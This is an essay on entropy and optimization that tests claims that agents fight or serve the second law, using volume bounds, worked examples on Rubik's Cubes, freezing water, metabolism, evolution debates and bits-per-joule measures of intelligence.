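Yudkowsky has also written that one system cannot gain mutual information about another without interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work. The work is not necessary if the memory starts out blank. In the two-bit demon's first step, the mutual information rises from 0 to 2 bits while the joint entropy stays the same, so the measurement requires no minimum amount of work.

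The claim about work holds for a memory that starts out random. The memory and the gas have 4 bits of joint entropy before the measurement and 2 bits after it, so at least 2 bits must go to the surroundings, which takes at least 5.7 × 10^-21 joules of work at 300 K. A blank memory doesn't require this work because it is already a form of fuel. Bennett noted in 1982 that a tape full of zeros can do useful work as it becomes random, and that even a tape with the digits of pi can, since a short calculation reproduces them.

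Over a complete cycle, in which the memory ends up blank again, Yudkowsky's claim is therefore right. Whether the entropy is released during measurement or during erasure, a distinction he called a matter of words and perspective, does matter for an agent with a large blank memory, which can learn and act for a long time before it has to release any entropy into its surroundings. The claim about interaction also needs a small qualification, because two systems that never meet can come to share information if both receive copies of the same message.

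### A limit on optimization by volume

Liouville's theorem also limits how much a closed system can optimize, when optimization is measured by phase volume. Volumes here are fractions of all the microstates available to the system. The proof has four steps.

1. The system starts at a random point in a region of volume 2^-k. The number k is its initial order, meaning the number of bits by which its entropy is below the maximum.
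2. After any length of time, the region has changed shape but still has volume 2^-k, and the system is equally likely to be anywhere in it.
3. A target of volume 2^-n cannot contain more of the region than its own volume.
4. The chance that the system is in the target is the share of the region that lies inside it, which is at most 2^-n divided by 2^-k.

So the chance of reaching the target is at most 2^(k−n).

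An agent inside the system does not change the result, because its plans, sensors and memory are part of the starting state. A system with 100 bits of initial order may reach a 100-bit target every time, but it reaches a 101-bit target with probability at most 1/2 and a 110-bit target with probability at most 1/1024. For any ranking of the microstates fixed in advance, the average optimization power is at most 1.44 bits more than the initial order. The 1.44 bits are the average score of a random state when there are very many states.

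With no initial order, k is 0 and the chance of success is at most 2^-n, the same as for a random draw. For example, the ten-particle gas is in the left half of its box about one time in a thousand.

Reliable optimization of n bits, in this measure, takes at least n bits of initial order. This requirement adds across independent goals, since reaching independent targets of 30 and 50 bits together amounts to reaching one target of 80 bits. The bound also reproduces the second law, because a target that the system reaches reliably has at least as much volume as the starting region, and so at least as much Boltzmann entropy. The chance of ending up in any particular macrostate whose entropy is m bits lower than at the start is at most 2^-m.

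*Generalized Heat Engine* contains a version with coins that each independently show heads with probability 0.2, so each has 0.72 bits of entropy. Suppose a reversible process is used to make as many coins as possible almost certain to show heads. The other coins must then hold all the information about the original arrangement, and each can hold at most one bit. With 1000 coins, at least about 722 must hold the information, so at most about 278 can become almost certain. The initial order is also 1000 − 722 = 278 bits.

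Setting a target to a chosen state requires order as well as knowledge. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) considers a lock that copies a long message to a target if the agent enters the right key. A single bit of knowledge about the key can then control any number of bits in the target. In a reversible world, the lock cannot overwrite the target and has to swap the message with the target's old contents, so setting n random bits uses up n bits that the agent had prepared. The lock also needs two "fuel" bits, a 0 and a 1, to compare the key with the code. Afterward, these bits hold the result of the comparison instead of a known 0 and 1. The entropy of the whole world, treated as one string of bits, never changes.

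Yudkowsky argued that we can optimize only because we care about some variables and not others. If our preferences did not separate the switch from the waste heat, he wrote, the second law would prohibit us from ever optimizing anything. The volume bound is less strict. It allows up to k bits of reliable optimization toward any set of preferred microstates, even one that depends on the position of every molecule. An agent could not satisfy such preferences in practice, because it would have to control every molecule. But the second law rules out optimization completely only in a system with no initial order.

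### What can be small in Flint's closed system

Flint's optimizing systems are closed, so by Liouville's theorem a set of microstates keeps the same phase-space volume as it evolves. If every microstate in the basin ends up in the target, the target's phase-space volume must be at least as large as the basin's.

Whether the target is small can depend on the variables used to describe the system. When a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, its position narrows from 64 possible places to one. Friction turns the ball's energy into heat, which multiplies the number of possible microstates of the ground and air by far more than 64. The target is therefore small if the system is described by the ball's position, but not if it is described by the position of every molecule.

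In Flint's example of a building crew in a sealed chamber, the positions of the bricks and beams narrow to those in the blueprint. The entropy removed from those positions goes into warm air, exhaled carbon dioxide and the builders' memories of where the materials had been. The basin of attraction has to be a tiny part of the chamber's phase space, because nearly all of the chamber's microstates contain no living builders, only a lukewarm mixture without food or fuel.

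The volume bound also limits how many times the crew can recover from a disturbance. Suppose that every night someone outside the chamber removes one of 16 walls, chosen at random. Each removal adds 4 bits of uncertainty about the chamber, which the crew can move out of the walls but not out of the chamber. If the chamber starts with k bits of order and the finished house is an n-bit target, the crew can reliably rebuild it on at most (k − n)/4 nights, though real builders would run out of food long before reaching this limit.

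## Bits of optimization compared with physical entropy

The building crew has to move only 4 bits of entropy a night out of the walls, but the builders' bodies produce far more thermodynamic entropy than that. One bit converts to only 9.57 × 10^-24 J/K, so the entropy changes in ordinary physical processes are much larger than those people cause by arranging cubes, cards and walls.

### A cube and the body that solves it

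Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube from an unknown position lowers its outcome entropy from 65.2 bits to 0. In physical units, that is

65.2 × 9.57 × 10^-24 J/K = 6.2 × 10^-22 J/K.

This is the least entropy that the surroundings must gain if the solver keeps no record of the starting position, not a loss of entropy in the plastic.

*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts an average adult's food intake at about 130 watts, of which metabolism uses 95. For a person who gives off 100 watts of heat near 300 K, the calculation is

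100 J/s ÷ 300 K = 0.33 J/K per second,

0.33 ÷ (9.57 × 10^-24) = 3.5 × 10^22 bits per second.

Measurements are consistent with this estimate. Brodeur, Notley and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Monitoring of Entropy Production and Entropy Flow in Humans*, calculated the metabolic heat of 11 middle-aged men from the oxygen they used and divided it by their core temperature. At rest in a 35 °C chamber, the men produced 0.18 J/K per second for each square meter of skin. Each man had about two square meters, so he produced about 0.36 J/K, or 3.8 × 10^22 bits, per second.

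In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies the cube and then solves it without looking. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) describes a record of 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of study in which the competitor took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A solver needs all 65 bits, because any fixed sequence of turns sends different positions to different positions and so cannot reduce the cube's entropy. By the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, removing each bit of entropy then takes one bit of information. Over the 12.78 seconds, a body giving off 100 watts produces 4.5 × 10^23 bits of thermodynamic entropy, about 7 × 10^21 for every bit removed from the cube.

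Zheng and Meister find that typing, playing video games and memorizing cards also run at roughly 10 bits per second. Eighty years at that rate adds up to 2.5 × 10^10 bits. The body produces that many bits of thermodynamic entropy in less than a trillionth of a second. The gap is partly due to the two figures measuring different things. For a typist, Zheng and Meister count only which characters appear, and treat the force of each keystroke as noise. The thermodynamic figure covers every molecule that the body's heat sets moving.

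Entropy production also depends much more on exertion than on achievement. The men in the study by Brodeur and colleagues gave off 400 watts of metabolic heat while pedaling a stationary bicycle, so they produced entropy about four times as fast as a person sitting still and solving a cube.

Textbooks sometimes cover both scales under one heading. OpenStax's *15.6 Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* calculates that melting a kilogram of ice raises its entropy by 1,220 J/K, and later states that gathering scattered marbles into a cup lowers the entropy of "that system". If each of 50 marbles could have been in any of a million places, gathering them removes about 1,000 bits of uncertainty, which converts to 10^-20 J/K. As with Mills's toys, the converted figure is not a thermodynamic entropy.

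### Freezing and heating a glass of water

Some goals do require large changes in thermodynamic entropy, but the change can go in either direction. Suppose one person wants to freeze 250 grams of water at 0 °C, and another wants to heat 250 grams from 20 to 90 °C for tea. Freezing happens at a constant temperature, so Clausius's formula only requires dividing the heat by the temperature. Heating changes the temperature, so the entropy changes from each small addition of heat must be summed. OpenStax's *4.6 Entropy* shows that the sum is the mass times the specific heat times the natural logarithm of the ratio of final to initial absolute temperature.

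Freezing: 0.25 kg × 334,000 J/kg = 83,500 J of heat removed, and 83,500 J ÷ 273 K = 306 J/K lost.

Heating: 0.25 kg × 4,186 J/(kg·K) × ln(363/293) = 224 J/K gained.

These changes equal 3.2 × 10^25 and 2.3 × 10^25 bits.

Optimization power depends on how likely each result would have been without anyone acting. An open window on a frosty night could freeze the water, and a faulty switch could turn on the kettle. If each has a one-in-a-million chance on a given evening, both results score 19.9 bits. Doubling the water to 500 grams would double the entropy changes but leave the scores the same.

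Water can also freeze without anyone intending it. LibreTexts' *18.04*, a chapter of a chemistry textbook, adds the entropy changes of the system and its surroundings to predict whether a process will happen on its own. Air at −20 °C gains 83,500 ÷ 253 = 330 J/K from the freezing water, which is more than the water loses, so the water freezes on its own. The table compares this with the two deliberate acts. It assumes that the freezer uses 30,000 joules of electricity and that all the kettle's heat goes into the water, and it leaves out the power station.

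| | Water | Everything else | Total | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating in a kettle | +224 J/K | 0 | +224 J/K | 20 bits |
| Freezing in a freezer | −306 J/K | +387 J/K | +81 J/K | 20 bits |
| Freezing outdoors at −20 °C | −306 J/K | +330 J/K | +24 J/K | 0 bits |

Neither the size nor the sign of the change in the water's entropy tracks optimization. The two deliberate acts have equal optimization scores, but one raises the water's entropy and the other lowers it. The two ways of freezing lower it by the same amount but have different scores. The change in total entropy doesn't track optimization either, because it mostly depends on how wasteful the process is. An ideal heat pump could heat the same water with about 7,600 joules of work, instead of the kettle's 73,000, and leave total entropy almost unchanged.

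The scores do become physical quantities if the baseline is a sealed kitchen at 20 °C with no appliances, where only the random motion of molecules could freeze or heat the water. Freezing would then lower the kitchen's total entropy by 21 J/K. Heating would lower it by 26 J/K, because the room would lose more entropy than the water gained. By the volume bound, the chance of freezing is at most one in 2^(2.2 × 10^24), and the chance of heating is at most one in 2^(2.7 × 10^24). Even here, the improbability depends on the entropy change of the whole kitchen, not of the water alone.

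### Dividing bits by joules

Several recent proposals connect the two scales by dividing a measure of information or skill by energy, or the other way around. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) divides a language model's accuracy by the power it uses, and reports a 5.3-fold improvement from 2023 to 2025 for models running on local devices. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) instead relates energy use to an intelligence score, and derives lower limits on the energy from the Landauer bound. Its sequel, *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026), defines the score as a weighted sum of a system's chances of success on a fixed list of tasks. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) measures the useful work a system does on its environment per nat (1.44 bits) of information it processes irreversibly.

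*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two measures in bits per joule, one for learning and one for control.

The learning measure counts the bits an agent's internal state gains about which environment it is in. A robot that identifies which of 16 equally likely mazes it is in has learned 4 bits. If it used 8 joules, it scores 0.5 bits per joule. The control measure counts "empowerment", the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings. A robot arm that can reliably put a block in any of eight places has 3 bits of empowerment. Neither count includes preferences, so a robot that always puts the block in the wrong place has the same empowerment as one that always puts it in the right place.

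Takahashi and Hayashi derive a limit for the learning measure in three steps.

1. The environment affects the agent only through the data it receives. The agent therefore cannot learn more about the environment than it learns about the data.
2. By a theorem of Goldt and Seifert, the information a learner gains about its data is at most the rise in its own physical entropy plus the heat it releases divided by T, with the sum converted to bits.
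3. If the learner works in a cycle, its own entropy does not change on average. Each bit learned then takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

At 300 K, Landauer's limit is 3.5 × 10^20 bits erased per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi suggest the same figure for control, but only as a plausible benchmark.

The limit fails if the agent starts with blank memory, as Maxwell's demon does before it measures a gas, and the energy needed to prepare that memory isn't counted. The bits per joule can then be arbitrarily high. To fix this, Takahashi and Hayashi count that energy, and they describe the resulting scores as "benchmark-relative rather than universal".

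The worked example compares two language models from the openly released Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model needs 0.45 fewer bits to encode each token (a word or part of a word) of a test text, which saves 4.5 × 10^8 bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule. This figure depends on the chosen length of the benchmark. With two billion tokens, the same models and training energy would give 0.2 bits per joule.

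A person who processes 10 bits per second and gives off 100 watts also processes 0.1 bits per joule. The match is a coincidence, because the earlier figure measures savings in encoding text and this one measures distinctions in behavior.

A bits-per-joule score relates bits of optimization to energy without making them the same quantity, just as physics limits how far a car can go on a liter of fuel without making distance a volume. The score is useful only because it differs between systems, whereas the conversion factor k ln 2 has the same value for every system to which it applies. The limit of 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule does link information to heat, but it is only an upper bound, and the Pythia example is more than 10^21 times below it. The joules in the denominator are not an entropy either, since heat has to be divided by a temperature to give one.

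### Crystals, hurricanes and three learners

Ice crystals are more ordered than liquid water but don't seem intelligent. Djordjevic (2026) makes this argument about crystals, hurricanes and flames in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*. All of them build or maintain local order, and some systems of this kind even retain information about their surroundings. But in Djordjevic's view, they lack internal structure that helps them predict what matters to them, act on it and recover from disturbances.

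Djordjevic therefore replaces the numerator with the gain in useful structure. Dividing this gain by the work dissipated gives the efficiency of learning. Useful structure is the information a system's internal state contains about future variables that matter for its survival or goal, beyond what its raw record of recent observations provides. A separate measure, "adaptive reach", is the average chance of success across a range of environments. Without it, a fully trained system that has stopped learning would score zero.

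A small calculation compares three learners that each see two random bits in each of eight rounds. One bit determines which action is correct, and the other is irrelevant. The rule learner stores only the relevant bit, the lookup table stores both, and the noise memorizer stores only the irrelevant one. Efficiency here is the useful bits times kT ln 2, divided by the work dissipated.

| | Bits stored | Useful bits | Work dissipated | Efficiency | Accuracy in training | Adaptive reach |
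|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 1 | 16 kT ln 2 | 0.0625 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Lookup table | 2 | 1 | 24 kT ln 2 | 0.0417 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Noise memorizer | 1 | 0 | 16 kT ln 2 | 0 | 50% | 0.00 |

The rule learner and the noise memorizer store the same number of bits and dissipate the same work. Only a criterion for which bit is useful distinguishes them, and Djordjevic concedes that physics alone does not supply one. This criterion plays the same role as the preference ordering in optimization power.

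Djordjevic assumes the work figures rather than measuring them. He assigns two erased bits per round to a one-bit memory and three to the lookup table, and counts the Landauer minimum as the work for each bit. He also relies on the Landauer bound to keep the efficiency finite as dissipation approaches zero, but that limit would not hold here either if blank memory were available without any work to prepare it.

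The bound alone does not favor useful information, but a theorem by Susanne Still and colleagues comes closer to doing so. A system driven by an outside signal must dissipate at least kT of work for each nat it stores that does not help predict the signal. Djordjevic notes that this result supports leaving useless memory out of the numerator but does not explain intelligent control.

### Sorted air and human writing

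Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, proposes a score for how much a system raises the probability of outcomes that are valid but would be rare without it. Depending on the case, "valid" means physically possible, grammatical or functional. If such outcomes have probability δ under a passive baseline and P with the system acting, the score is P/δ − 1. Despite the paper's title, the score does not divide by energy.

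If the system always succeeds, log₂(score + 1) equals log₂(1/δ). This is Yudkowsky's optimization power for reaching the valid set, provided the preference ordering ranks everything in the set equally and above everything else. The score is therefore closer to his measure than to thermodynamic entropy, which is measured in joules per kelvin.

Thermodynamic entropy appears in one example, Maxwell's demon. The chance that a gas's entropy spontaneously falls by ΔS is roughly e^(−ΔS/k), so a demon that reliably brings about the fall scores about e^(ΔS/k). The base-2 logarithm of this score is ΔS converted to bits. The table gives the logarithms for several of Chattopadhyay's examples and for the freezer measured against the sealed kitchen.

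| System | Passive baseline | Log of the score plus one |
|---|---|---|
| Gas left alone | The gas itself | 0 bits |
| GPT-5 writing a sentence | 5 × 10^21 equally likely sentences | 46 bits |
| Expert human writing a sentence | 5 × 10^21 equally likely sentences | 49 bits |
| Demon lowering a gas's entropy by 10^-19 J/K | Random motion of molecules | 10,400 bits |
| Demon sorting a cubic millimeter of air | Random motion of molecules | 1.5 to 7.6 × 10^15 bits |
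| Freezer making 250 grams of ice | Random motion of molecules | At least 2.2 × 10^24 bits |

By this measure, a household freezer scores far higher than an expert writer. Chattopadhyay warns that a poor baseline can distort the score and that the demons' figures don't account for measuring, remembering and erasing. The main problem is that the rows use different reference measures. The baseline for the gas comes from physics, while the baseline for sentences comes from an estimate of the number of interpretable English sentences, about ten million of which Chattopadhyay considers exemplary.

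Another weakness of the estimated gap between GPT-5 and the human writer is that the formula behind it treats less predictable text as better. Chattopadhyay estimates a Shannon entropy of 0.74 bits per character for GPT-5's prose and 0.77 for books from Project Gutenberg, an online library. Over 100 characters the difference is 3 bits, so he takes GPT-5 to be one-eighth as likely to write an exemplary sentence. The same formula would make a program that types random letters and spaces, at 4.75 bits per character, about 2^398 times as likely as the human writer to do so. Chattopadhyay describes the correction as an approximation and intends the separate validity condition to exclude nonsense.

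Chattopadhyay also proves that a high score requires an accurate internal model of the rare outcomes. The proof assumes that the system's actions do not make outcomes more likely if the model fails to identify them. A freezer violates this assumption, because the cold makes ice more likely whether or not anything in the machine represents ice.

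## The argument that agents fight the second law

People who describe agents as fighting the second law of thermodynamics rarely write out their argument. In full, it goes:

1. Optimizers bring about improbable outcomes.
2. Improbable outcomes have low entropy.
3. The second law drives systems toward high entropy.
4. Therefore, optimizers act against the second law.

Each of the three premises is true on some reading, but no single reading makes them all true. If "improbable" means that an outcome would rarely happen without the agent, then optimizers do bring about improbable outcomes, but those outcomes can have high or low entropy. If it means that only a small share of an isolated system's microstates fit the outcome, then improbable outcomes do have low entropy, but the volume bound prevents any agent from reliably reaching them from a state of higher entropy.

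### Improbable outcomes with high entropy

Suppose a camper wants to burn a kilogram of dry wood. If the wood would catch fire by itself on one evening in a billion, lighting it scores 30 bits of optimization power. The fire releases about 16 million joules into air at 290 K, which raises entropy by about 55,000 J/K. The outcome is very improbable without the camper, and it has far higher entropy than the unburned wood and cold air.

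Going from "improbable" to "low entropy" changes the reference measure. The 30 bits depend on how often woodpiles catch fire on their own, while the 55,000 J/K depends on how many microstates the wood and air have before and after the fire.

Altair's *Introduction to abstract entropy* helps explain why the step seems natural. Altair labels each possible state with a string of binary digits and defines the state's entropy as the length of its label. Only two strings have length one, four have length two and eight have length three, so few states can have short labels. Altair concludes that low-entropy states are rare "because short binary strings are rare", and not for any deeper physical reason.

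A rare state has a short label only if somebody gives it one. People who like solving Rubik's Cubes would give the shortest label to the solved position, but they could give it to any other position instead. The thermodynamic entropy of a gas involves no such choice, because it depends on how many microstates share the gas's large-scale properties.

Some versions of the argument also claim that improbable outcomes are ordered and that order means low entropy. In *Remarks on Granville Sewell's treatment of "Entropy and Evolution"* (2015), the physicist Daniel Styer gives a counterexample to the claim that order means low entropy. A bowl of smashed ice looks messier than the smooth water it melts into, but the ice has lower entropy. Styer adds that tables list the entropies of substances, but no procedure measures disorder. He also quotes a 2015 *New York Times* editorial that refers to "forces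 of entropy", and points out that force and entropy have different units.

### A law about totals applied to a part

The second law applies only to the total entropy of an isolated system, so it does not imply that every system moves toward high entropy. Styer (2014) notes in *Reply to creationwiki page "Pseudoscience in the American Journal of Physics"* that the entropy of a system open to outside influences may fall, stay the same or rise. Water that freezes outdoors loses entropy with no agent involved.

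Isolated systems do not always become more uniform. Oil and vinegar separate on their own, and Styer gives a similar example from metallurgy. If a uniform mixture of iron and 30 percent chromium stays at 600 °C, it gradually separates into regions with about 22 percent chromium and regions with about 46 percent. The separated state has the highest entropy available.

The second law also doesn't specify how fast entropy must increase, and many arrangements that people care about don't change on their own. A solved cube left on a shelf stays solved. In *What is Life?*, Erwin Schrödinger (1944) compared the growth of entropy to papers piling up on a writing desk, but he noted that the counterpart of random heat motion there is our habit of handling things without putting them back, so the owner's habit, rather than the second law, makes the desk messy.

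The argument fails if its premise about the second law covers only total entropy. A person solving a Rubik's cube produces about 7 × 10^21 bits of thermodynamic entropy for every bit of uncertainty they remove about the cube, so total entropy rises, whereas an agent acting against the second law would have to make it fall.

### Schrödinger's negative entropy

Schrödinger wrote that an organism feeds on "negative entropy". He reasoned that everything an organism does produces entropy, and that it would die if this entropy accumulated in its body. Replacing atoms or calories cannot alone explain the value of eating, he argued, because one nitrogen atom or calorie is as good as another and an adult body contains a roughly constant amount of both. The organism must therefore take in something that offsets the entropy it produces.

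Schrödinger wrote that an organism feeds on negative entropy. He then put it less paradoxically, saying that the essential thing in metabolism is that the organism frees itself of the entropy it cannot help producing. This describes a subsystem passing entropy to its surroundings, which is compatible with the second law. Schrödinger also wrote that living matter does not escape the established laws of physics.

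Other physicists objected to the phrase. Schrödinger responded in a note that, according to Energy Philosophy's *What is Thermodynamic 'Negative Entropy'?*, he wrote after the book first came out. He explained that he would have discussed free energy instead if he had been writing only for physicists, but that ordinary readers might not notice the difference between "free energy" and "energy".

In the note, Schrödinger also responds to an objection from the physicist Franz Simon. Schrödinger had argued that food is valuable because its molecules are highly ordered, but Simon objected that this does not explain why people cannot live on charcoal or diamond. Schrödinger agreed, but added that coal, together with the oxygen needed to burn it, is also highly ordered. When the coal burns, the system gives off a great deal of heat, and its entropy ends up about the same as before.

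Standard chemical data support this. The table compares the entropy of the fuel and oxygen with that of the products, and adds the entropy the surroundings gain from the heat. It assumes that all the energy released becomes heat, given off at 298 K for carbon and at 310 K, body temperature, for glucose.

| Fuel | Entropy gained by the matter | Entropy gained by the surroundings from heat |
|---|---|---|
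| 12 grams of carbon | 3 J/K | 1,320 J/K |
| 180 grams of glucose, a sugar | 260 J/K | 9,040 J/K |

Carbon and oxygen have almost the same entropy as the carbon dioxide they form, so "negative entropy" cannot explain why carbon is a fuel and carbon dioxide is waste. Free energy can, because it also includes the energy that burning releases. When the body uses glucose, the matter that leaves has more entropy than the matter that entered, but the difference is only about 3 percent of the net entropy the body gives off. The rest leaves with the heat. In his note, Schrödinger withdraws the joke about menus and says that giving off heat is "not accidental, but essential".

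An organism can therefore keep its own entropy from rising if it passes entropy to its surroundings as fast as it produces it. This corrected version of Schrödinger's claim is thermodynamic and does not involve goals or preferences. A candle flame also keeps a steady shape by taking in fuel and giving off heat.

### Entropy in variables nobody cares about

In October 2008, Yudkowsky described taking physical entropy out of variables we care about and dumping it into variables we don't care about as "pretty much what life is all about". He added that this lowers the total "entropy" (his quotation marks) of the universe relative to our preferences. The best reading is that an agent can improve the variables it cares about while total thermodynamic entropy rises.

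An agent can reduce the entropy of part of its environment, as when it forces a switch of unknown position to 1. But this is too narrow as a general description of life. A dandelion spreads its seeds over a wide area, which makes their locations less predictable. A camper who burns wood does not reduce the wood's entropy either.

*Measuring Optimization Power* also contains the stronger claim that the second law would rule out optimization for a mind that cared about every variable. The volume bound shows that this claim does not always hold, and a small example shows when it does.

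Suppose a mind wants a switch to be at 1 and a photon to be vertically polarized, and scores one point for each wish that comes true. A second mind cares only about the switch. Each mind may rearrange the four joint states of switch and photon in any way that does not merge two of them. The table gives each mind's average score before it acts and the best average it can reach.

| Before either mind acts | Cares about both: before | Best | Cares only about the switch: before | Best |
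|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch unknown, photon vertical | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Switch at 0, photon vertical | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch unknown, photon horizontal | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both unknown | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The top row is Yudkowsky's example, and he is right about it. Forcing the switch to 1 moves its uncertainty into the photon, so a mind that cares about both gains nothing. But the same mind can gain by flipping a switch it knows is at 0 or rotating a photon it knows is horizontal. When both are unknown, even a mind that cares only about the switch cannot improve its score. Caring about everything equally prevents optimization only when the known variables are already as the mind wants them.

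Yudkowsky went on to say that optimization is futile for a mind with "maxentropy preferences". If he meant a completely random ranking of outcomes, that conclusion does not follow either. Someone with a random ranking of Rubik's Cube positions can write down their favorite in only 65 bits, and can then reach it as easily as the solved position. With a random ranking of the microstates of a kilogram of air, naming the favorite would take about 7 × 10^26 bits. No mind could store that many bits or steer the molecules into that microstate, but this is because of limits on memory and control rather than the second law.

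### "Fight against nature"

In October 2022, Altair wrote that one reason to study entropy is that it measures how improbable an outcome is and how hard people would have to "fight against nature" to bring it about. If "nature" means whatever would have happened without the agent, this improbability is a surprisal, and the agent need not be working against any physical law.

The word "fight" fits best when a variable drifts away from the desired value and the agent has to keep correcting it. The bit that flips at random once per second is an example, since keeping it at 0 for 99 percent of the time takes at least 6.5 bits of information per second. The amount of correction needed depends on how quickly the variable drifts, not on how improbable the desired value is. A solved cube, for example, needs no correction, however improbable its position is.

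Unlikely outcomes can also be easy to bring about. The camper needs only a match to get 30 bits, because the wood keeps burning on its own once lit. In such cases, the agent removes an obstacle to a process that the second law already favors.

### Whether evolution breaks the second law

Some opponents of evolution argue that it violates the second law because it turns simple organisms into complex ones, which they take to have lower entropy. This argument has the same form as the one about agents, with natural selection in place of the agent, and contains the same mistakes. The Earth is not an isolated system, so its living things can lose entropy if something else gains at least as much.

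Bunn (2009), in *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics*, first identifies the Sun, the Earth, and the radiation that leaves them as a system that the law does cover. Almost no entropy arises when the Sun or the Earth radiates, because the energy goes from each body to radiation at the same temperature. Entropy arises when the cool Earth absorbs sunlight, taking in 1.2 × 10^17 watts at about 300 K and producing roughly 4 × 10^14 J/K every second. Bunn leaves out the much larger amount that would arise if the Earth's radiation eventually warmed deep space, because that probably never happens and could not help life on Earth anyway.

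#### Styer's estimate

Styer had compared this figure with the entropy decrease due to evolution in a 2008 article. His calculation goes as follows.

1. Suppose each organism is 1000 times "more improbable" than its counterpart of a century ago, meaning that one-thousandth as many microstates fit its description.
2. Its entropy is then lower by k ln 1000, or 9.5 × 10^-23 J/K.
3. With about 10^32 organisms alive, the decrease is 9.5 × 10^9 J/K per century, or about 3 J/K per second.

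Styer's original article estimated that evolution lowers entropy by about 300 J/K per second, as Klauber (2010) reports in *Evolution and Earth's Entropy*. This was too high because it spread a century's decrease over a single year. Styer's 2014 erratum corrects the figure to less than 3.02 J/K per second. The entropy from sunlight is more than 10^14 times as large.

Bunn objected that Styer had not justified the factor of 1000, which is probably far too low. An *E. coli* bacterium contains about four million protein molecules, each a chain of around 300 amino acids. Fixing one amino acid in place reduces the number of microstates by a factor of at least 10. Building one protein therefore reduces it by a factor of about 10^299, and building all of them by about 10^(10^9). Over four billion years, this averages a factor of 10^25 per century.

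Replacing 1000 with 10^25 in Styer's calculation makes the entropy decrease only about eight times as large, or 25 J/K per second, because the decrease depends on the logarithm of that factor. The larger weakness is that "1000 times more improbable" is a thermodynamic statement only by Styer's definition, and an organism's fitness is not the same as its number of microstates. A change of one letter in a gene can make a bacterium much better at surviving without appreciably changing the entropy of its DNA.

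#### Bunn's upper limit

Bunn's own calculation makes no assumption about how improbable organisms are. It compares the Earth with an imaginary "Dead-Earth" on which all the atoms of living things are in simple gas molecules in the atmosphere. Bunn then treats every living thing on the real Earth as if it had no entropy, as though each atom had to be in one exact quantum state, which greatly overstates the entropy decrease that life requires.

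All living things together contain fewer than 10^43 molecules' worth of matter, even with a generous allowance for elements other than carbon. Moving each molecule out of the atmosphere lowers entropy by about 10k, so the total reduction is at most about 10^44 k. Sunlight produces that much entropy in less than four months, and life has existed for about four billion years.

*Can entropy be defined for, and the Second Law applied to living systems?* (2017) rejects both the second-law argument against evolution and the usual defense. It argues that entropy is not a measure of disorder and that evolution has no relationship to the increase in entropy. This is a good reason to distrust figures such as Styer's 1000. It matters less for Bunn's limit, which does not treat entropy as disorder and needs no exact value for an organism's entropy, since that entropy cannot be below zero.

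Klauber adds that Styer and Bunn did not explain how the Earth itself loses entropy. He points to the difference between day and night temperatures. A joule that arrives at 290 K and leaves at 280 K brings in 3.45 millijoules per kelvin of entropy and takes away 3.57, so the Earth loses entropy even though its energy is unchanged. He finds that the entropy decrease required for evolution is many orders of magnitude smaller than this loss.

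#### Improbable is not the same as forbidden

The mathematician Granville Sewell accepts that evolution does not violate the second law as it stands. He has suggested a broader law under which natural forces do not do describable things that are extremely improbable at the microscopic level. Styer replied with counterexamples, noting that snow crystallizes, hurricanes grow out of breezes and acorns become oaks. He added that an improbable event, such as his checking account reaching a million dollars, need not break the second law.

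Sewell's proposal works only if "improbable" means improbable under random rearrangement of molecules, but an acorn is quite likely to grow given soil and sunlight. The second law also cannot explain why evolution happened, because, as Styer observes, it holds on the Moon too, where nothing has evolved.

### Agents as servants of the second law

Some writers claim the reverse, that agents exist to increase entropy. In 2024, Quanta Magazine described people as "despite our best intentions, agents of entropy". This is correct if it means that everything people do raises total entropy. Others go further and say that the purpose of life is to spread out energy.

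Merlo and Barandiaran (2024), in *Beyond fatalism*, criticize Rod Swenson's proposal that nature selects whichever available paths increase entropy fastest. Swenson's example is a warm house in winter. Heat leaks slowly through the walls, but if someone opens a window, most of it escapes there. Merlo and Barandiaran ask what opened the window, since the temperature difference does not turn the latch, however large it is. The builders also designed the house to keep heat in, and organisms store energy for later use instead of releasing it as quickly as possible.

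Swenson's principle therefore does not specify which paths are available, and an explanation of a house or an organism has to include that. To say that agents fight the second law, or that they serve it, is to treat a limit on total entropy as an explanation of what agents do.

### Viability: staying in existence

Physicists have developed more careful accounts of agents and entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, start from Schrödinger's idea that living things must keep their entropy low, and ask how much of an organism's information about its environment helps it do so. (Staying within a limited range of states is also the starting point of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle.)

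"Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics" (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines a system's "degree of existence", or viability, as the negative of the Shannon entropy of its states at some later time. It uses this measure because only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of an organism's atoms are alive, so a system whose state is very uncertain is unlikely to be in one of them.

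Suppose a system has 2^100 possible states and can survive in 2^20 of them. If the entropy of its state is 90 bits, the chance that it is in a survivable state is at most about 13 percent. If the entropy is 20 bits, the chance could be as high as 100 percent, or it could be zero if the system is confined to states it cannot survive in. Low entropy is therefore necessary for reliable survival but not sufficient. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this, and add that entropy does not track identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

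#### The scrambling test

Kolchinsky and Wolpert test whether information matters to a system by comparing what actually happens with what would happen if the system's connection to its particular surroundings were random, as if systems had been shuffled among environments of the same kind. If the system is less viable in the random case, the information was helping it.

- Swapping rocks between fields makes no difference to how many have crumbled after a year.
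- Moving hurricanes to other warm seas under cool air makes little difference after an hour, even though a hurricane needs a constant flow of energy.
- Moving birds that have hidden food to other forests makes them more likely to starve, because they no longer know where any food is.

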